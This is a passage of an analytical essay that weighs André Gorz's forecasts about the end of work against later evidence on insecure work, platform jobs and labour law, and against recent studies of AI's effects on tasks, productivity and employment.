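Spain provides the best evidence about what causes insecure work. After a 1984 reform made temporary contracts easier to use, the share of employees on them rose to about a third. A 2021 reform restricted these contracts, and the share fell from about a quarter to about a sixth within a few years. Some of the new permanent jobs are seasonal, so the improvement is smaller than it looks, but technology still cannot explain changes this fast. Gorz thought employers could impose insecurity because automation left them with an endless reserve of unemployed people. High unemployment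 surely helped them, but how far they could use it to impose insecurity depended in large part on the law.

### Food delivery and the gig economy

Granter and Aroles credit Gorz with foreseeing the gig economy, in which people find short jobs through digital platforms. They point to a 1988 passage in which Gorz describes households that order their shopping through Prestel, an early British online service, and have hot meals delivered instead of cooking. They see this as a forerunner of Deliveroo and DoorDash.

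Gorz attributed this future to what he called the dominant economic thinking, and he named economists from employers' organisations who saw many potential jobs in such services. He himself asked who would do the work and whether they could afford the same service. He also noticed that modern servants mostly worked for companies, which hired them out part-time or paid them by the piece. That arrangement resembles a delivery platform more closely than the shopping terminal does.

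Surveys in Europe and the United States have usually found that platform work is the main job of between 1% and 3% of workers, though many more people do it occasionally. It is a conspicuous example of the insecurity Gorz described, but it is too rare as a main job to make the 50% forecast accurate.

It also contradicts what he wrote in 1980, when he expected automation to eliminate most casual and temporary jobs fairly soon. That would have left few gig workers. Casual work survived because machines were bad at much of it, such as carrying a meal up a staircase, and because firms had little reason to invest in machines when people would do the work for low pay. By 1988 Gorz was describing an economy that created such jobs in large numbers. The later forecast was better, but he never properly reconciled it with the earlier one.

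### The rights attached to a job

Castel accused Gorz of mistaking the degradation of employment for its disappearance, and thought he had also undervalued what an ordinary job provided. By the 1960s, after a century of conflict and compromise, French labour law limited the employer's power, and a job brought social insurance as well as a wage. Castel called this a form of social citizenship and saw almost a difference in kind between the protected employee and the early industrial worker. He thought Gorz had gone back to treating labour as a mere commodity, as it had been before labour law.

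This led Castel to oppose an income for everyone regardless of work, which Gorz had criticised in 1994 but later supported. Castel expected any such income to be too low to live on. Employers could then hire people cheaply because the state was already covering part of their living costs, and workers would have given up the protections attached to their jobs in exchange for that income.

A defender of Gorz can point to *Critique of Economic Reason*, which takes the value of a job seriously. Gorz wrote there that a farmer's daughter who goes to work in a canning factory gains a new social status. Her duties now have legal limits, and she is free to go once she has finished them, as she never was with family obligations. He called access to paid work in the public sphere "a necessary part of the right to citizenship". Castel knew a similar passage from 1994 and was surprised that Gorz had later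 lost sight of the point. This defence therefore works well for Gorz's writing in the 1980s but less well for his last books.

Another defence is that critics misunderstand what he thought was ending. La Vie des idées' *Andre Gorz Thinker of Emancipation* accepts the label "end of work" but objects that it misses the subtlety of his analysis and how it developed. In an interview about his 1997 book, Gorz (2017) distinguished paid employment from work in the broad sense, which he said would last as long as humanity. This answers anyone who thinks he expected people to stop working, but not Castel, because Gorz had written that wage labour was being abolished too.

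Gorz's defenders have a stronger case about people without secure jobs, because if rights come with a permanent job, those who cannot get one have fewer rights. Gorz warned that unions could end up as a mutual insurance scheme for their permanent members. Castel accepted that the link between work and protection had weakened badly since the 1970s. He wanted to rebuild it for people who move between jobs, and he cited French union proposals for protection that would follow workers through their careers.

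Many insecure workers seem to want secure jobs, as Castel wanted for them. Gorz had hoped that people without a settled job would look for meaning outside work and perhaps become a force for change. Granter and Aroles find that they more often demand security and dignity in their jobs, citing union campaigns by Starbucks staff and protests by delivery riders. In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive that follows the same principle. Where a platform controls how people work, the law must presume that they are its employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

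## What AI changes in the argument

As factories came to need fewer people, most of the new jobs were in services and offices. AI can now do some office work. That weakens Stoléru's reply to Gorz, which was that the money saved by using machines would pay people to do other work. Yet few of the writers who have returned to Gorz in the 2020s use his work to make this point. Most are more interested in what he thought work was for.

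### Who reads Gorz now

The French philosopher Céline Marty published a long study of Gorz in 2025. Vaillant, in *L'autogestion, partout, tout le temps*, describes its main thread as self-management, which Gorz applied first to production, then to people's needs and finally to their time. *Pour sauver la planète, nous devons libérer le temps* (Marty and Holemans, April 2026) discusses what Gorz offers younger readers. Marty thinks his 1988 book fits present-day France, where politicians still praise hard work and want to create jobs no matter what, even for dog walkers and sushi couriers. She mentions neither AI nor his job forecasts. She argues for working less on ecological grounds, because rich societies produce too much and so work too much. Her argument doesn't depend on work disappearing, and there would be less reason to campaign for shorter hours if automation were already cutting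 them by 2% a year.

The economist Jean-Marie Harribey discusses the forecasts in *Gorz contre lui-même ?* (2026), a review of the new edition of *L'immatériel* (*The Immaterial*), which Gorz first published in 2003. At that time, Gorz still wrote of a workforce "in continual decline". Harribey answers that the number of wage earners in the world is growing and that labour productivity hardly rises any more. The first point is weak because Gorz's forecasts were about rich countries, but the second challenges a central part of his reasoning.

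Granter and Aroles also discuss the forecasts, but they mention AI only in passing, as the latest supposed cause in a long series of warnings about mass unemployment. They do not think the end of work is in sight, though they find the idea useful for imagining other ways to live. Working Library's short reading note *Exit strategy* comes closest to applying Gorz directly to AI. It sets his 1997 call for an "Exodus" from work-based society beside the promises of AI's promoters to eliminate millions of jobs. Novara Media's *6 Things André Gorz Can Teach Us About Building a Post-Work Society* draws a more cautious lesson from him, that AI may lighten people's labour but a freer society cannot rest on machinery that its users neither understand nor control.

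### Gorz on artificial intelligence

Gorz wrote about AI in *The Immaterial*, but not as a threat to jobs. In Harribey's summary, he saw it as the most prominent of a set of technologies that might lead to a "post-human civilisation", in which artificial life would endanger life itself. He distinguished formal knowledge, which people can write down and store, from the know-how they gain by living, and he feared that science would discredit this know-how.

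The book's argument about knowledge matters more for employment. Gorz claimed that the value of goods now came mainly from the knowledge in them rather than the labour. Knowledge costs almost nothing to copy, so firms profit by restricting access to it. Harribey rejects Gorz's claim about value, arguing that knowledge is productive only as long as workers carry it.

In 2003 that was a strong objection, because a legal textbook is of little use without a lawyer. It is weaker now that a language model can draft a contract. *Gemini m'a menti* (Gheeraert, 2026) defends a position close to Harribey's, pointing out that AI models store centuries of human work and still rely on badly paid people to label data and filter violent content. That is true, but the past work stored in a model does not create future work for translators, and employment depends on how many new hours of work firms still have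 to pay for.

### Carbonell's objection

The sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell thinks the debate about the end of work is misleading. In *Le futur du travail* (2022), he argues that besides replacing people, new technology changes the skills a job needs, makes people work harder and gives managers more control. He describes French warehouses where workers used to collect goods from a paper list, in whatever order they thought best. A voice in a headset now tells them which parcel to collect next. Output per worker rose by 10% to 15%, and the workers lost the one part of the job that called for judgement.

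Carbonell also stresses the difference between tasks and jobs. Cash machines took over most of what American bank tellers did, yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but banks opened more branches, and this extra demand protected the job for thirty years. Then customers moved to banking by phone, branches closed, and there are now only about 350,000 tellers.

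Carbonell's chapter does not name Gorz, but it criticises one of his sources, the notebooks Marx wrote in 1857–58. Carbonell traces the left's belief in the end of work partly to these notebooks, in which Marx imagined science and machinery displacing labour as the main source of wealth. He notes that the idea had disappeared by the time Marx published *Capital* in 1867. This is a good reason not to rest a forecast on Marx's authority, but it is weak evidence about whether the forecast is right.

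In a 2025 book on AI, Carbonell extended the argument to skilled professions. According to Jarrige's *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, Carbonell sees AI as an "augmented" form of Taylorism, the practice of breaking skilled work into simple steps that managers can control. Translators, for example, now spend their time correcting machine drafts, which is duller and less secure than translating. International Viewpoint's *Technology creates monsters. The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, from December 2026, likewise calls AI an extreme application of Taylorism.

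Carbonell is persuasive about what happens to the people who keep their jobs, but the same change that makes their work worse can also reduce the amount of it. A translator who corrects drafts finishes more pages an hour, so paid hours fall unless clients order more pages.

### Tasks that AI can do

Carbonell's 2022 claim that AI was very far from working independently of the people who programmed it quickly became outdated. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take skilled people about an hour. The length of task at which models succeed half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and later models manage much longer tasks. Most of METR's test tasks involve software, where results are unusually easy to check.

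Much other professional work is harder to check. A client may not discover a mistake in a contract until there is a dispute. A firm can still save a lot of labour with a model that makes mistakes, as long as someone competent reviews its output.

Estimates of how many jobs AI could affect mostly concern tasks too. Lamy (2026), in *L'IA et la fin de la « valeur travail »*, reports figures from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) suggesting that AI might replace about 5% of jobs in developed countries and transform nearly one in four worldwide. The second figure covers every occupation in which generative AI could do at least some of the tasks. In the ILO's 2025 index, only 3.3% of the world's jobs, many of them clerical, fall into the most exposed group. Like the ILO's figures, the International Monetary Fund's estimate for developed economies is not a count of jobs lost. It is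 much higher, at up to 60% of jobs, because it also includes jobs in which AI would mainly help the worker.

### Jobs that have gone

By the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, American employment did not look like the start of Gorz's forecast. Unemployment was below 5%, and the number of payroll jobs had barely changed over the year. Payrolls would have to shrink by an average of almost 300,000 jobs a month for total hours to fall by a third in fifteen years if the working week stayed the same.

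Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are a poor measure of its effect, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A count of layoffs also leaves out vacancies that firms decided not to fill. AI also creates jobs, such as building data centres, but those jobs end when construction does, and a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to get one.

Unfilled vacancies hurt people who are looking for a first job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from a large American payroll company to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older people in the same occupations kept their jobs. The paper allows for shocks that hit whole firms, so the end of the pandemic hiring boom is a less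 likely explanation, though it may still account for part of the fall. This is probably the best evidence so far that AI is reducing demand for some kinds of worker.

European evidence points the other way. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Markets* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) followed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and found that chatbots had no effect on pay or recorded hours, ruling out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their time. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much on their own. Unemployment in the European Union was about 6% at the end of 2025, close to its lowest level since 2000.

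### Gorz's sum with AI in it

Gorz forecast that total hours worked would fall by a third in fifteen years, which requires productivity to grow about 2.7 percentage points a year faster than output. The first row below shows roughly what happened in American business between late 2019 and late 2025, and the other rows are hypothetical.

| Output growth a year | Productivity growth a year | Total hours after fifteen years |
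|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2% | +8% |
| 2.5% | 4% | −20% |
| 4% | 4% | No change |
| 2.5% | 5.2% | −33% |

Productivity growth of 5% a year is possible, since West Germany came close to it for thirty years after the war. American productivity grew at an annual rate of around 5% in the third quarter of 2025, but output grew slightly faster, so hours still rose. In the euro area, productivity has grown by well under 1% a year since 2019. Benanav's objection to earlier talk of automation was that productivity growth should have sped up and did not. In 2025 that objection still held for Europe but was less clear-cut for the United States.

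The delay may be partly because firms are slow to turn a capable model into cheaper production. Harribey's *Le(s) capitalisme(s) sur fond de révolution technique à base d'IA* cites a 2025 estimate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that 95% of companies' generative AI projects had created no measurable value, though models were much weaker then. Lamy's list of obstacles to a society without work includes uneven performance and the cost of reorganising firms, which are both real but may shrink as models improve.

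If productivity growth does speed up, higher demand could absorb the gain. Suppose AI halves the time a lawyer needs for a contract and the price falls by half. If clients then order twice as many contracts, lawyers work as many hours as before. If they order only a few more, they can spend the money they save on other things, such as restaurant meals or physiotherapy, and working hours shift to those services.

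New kinds of work could absorb it too. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that about six in ten American workers in 2018 were doing jobs that had not existed in 1940. Gheeraert observes that AI is already creating some new jobs in supervising systems and managing data. He worries that many will be pointless, with layers of people paid to watch machines meant to reduce staff. In the 1980s, Gorz had suspected that many service jobs were pointless too.

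Both escape routes assume that the extra work needs people. In the 1980s it did, because a robot that assembled typewriters could not keep accounts or answer customers' letters. If AI also drafts the additional contracts, the law firm's output and productivity both double, and its lawyers gain no hours of work. The same applies to a new occupation if AI can learn it as soon as it appears. In *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d'intelligence artificielle générale*, Acemoglu (2026) writes that if companies built systems that could match people at most economically valuable tasks, automation would reach highly skilled professions as well as routine jobs, with consequences he calls unprecedented. He wants developers to build tools that make human expertise more valuable instead.

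Some work would remain even then. People may still prefer a human nurse or teacher, and Gheeraert lists plumbers, electricians, farmers and refuse collectors among those whose jobs are hard for AI to take over. Office workers who lost their jobs could retrain for these trades, but they would compete with the people already in them and push down the pay.

That would also undermine Gorz's forecast about servants. He expected a secure core of skilled professionals to buy everyone else's time, but many of those professionals now do the work that AI is learning fastest. Suppose a consultant hires a cleaner for two hours at €16 an hour. If competition from AI halves the consultant's pay from €40 an hour to €20, the consultant has to work 96 minutes instead of 48 to pay the cleaner, and saves only 24 minutes. If the consultant's pay falls to €16, hiring help saves no time, and the cleaner loses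 a client.
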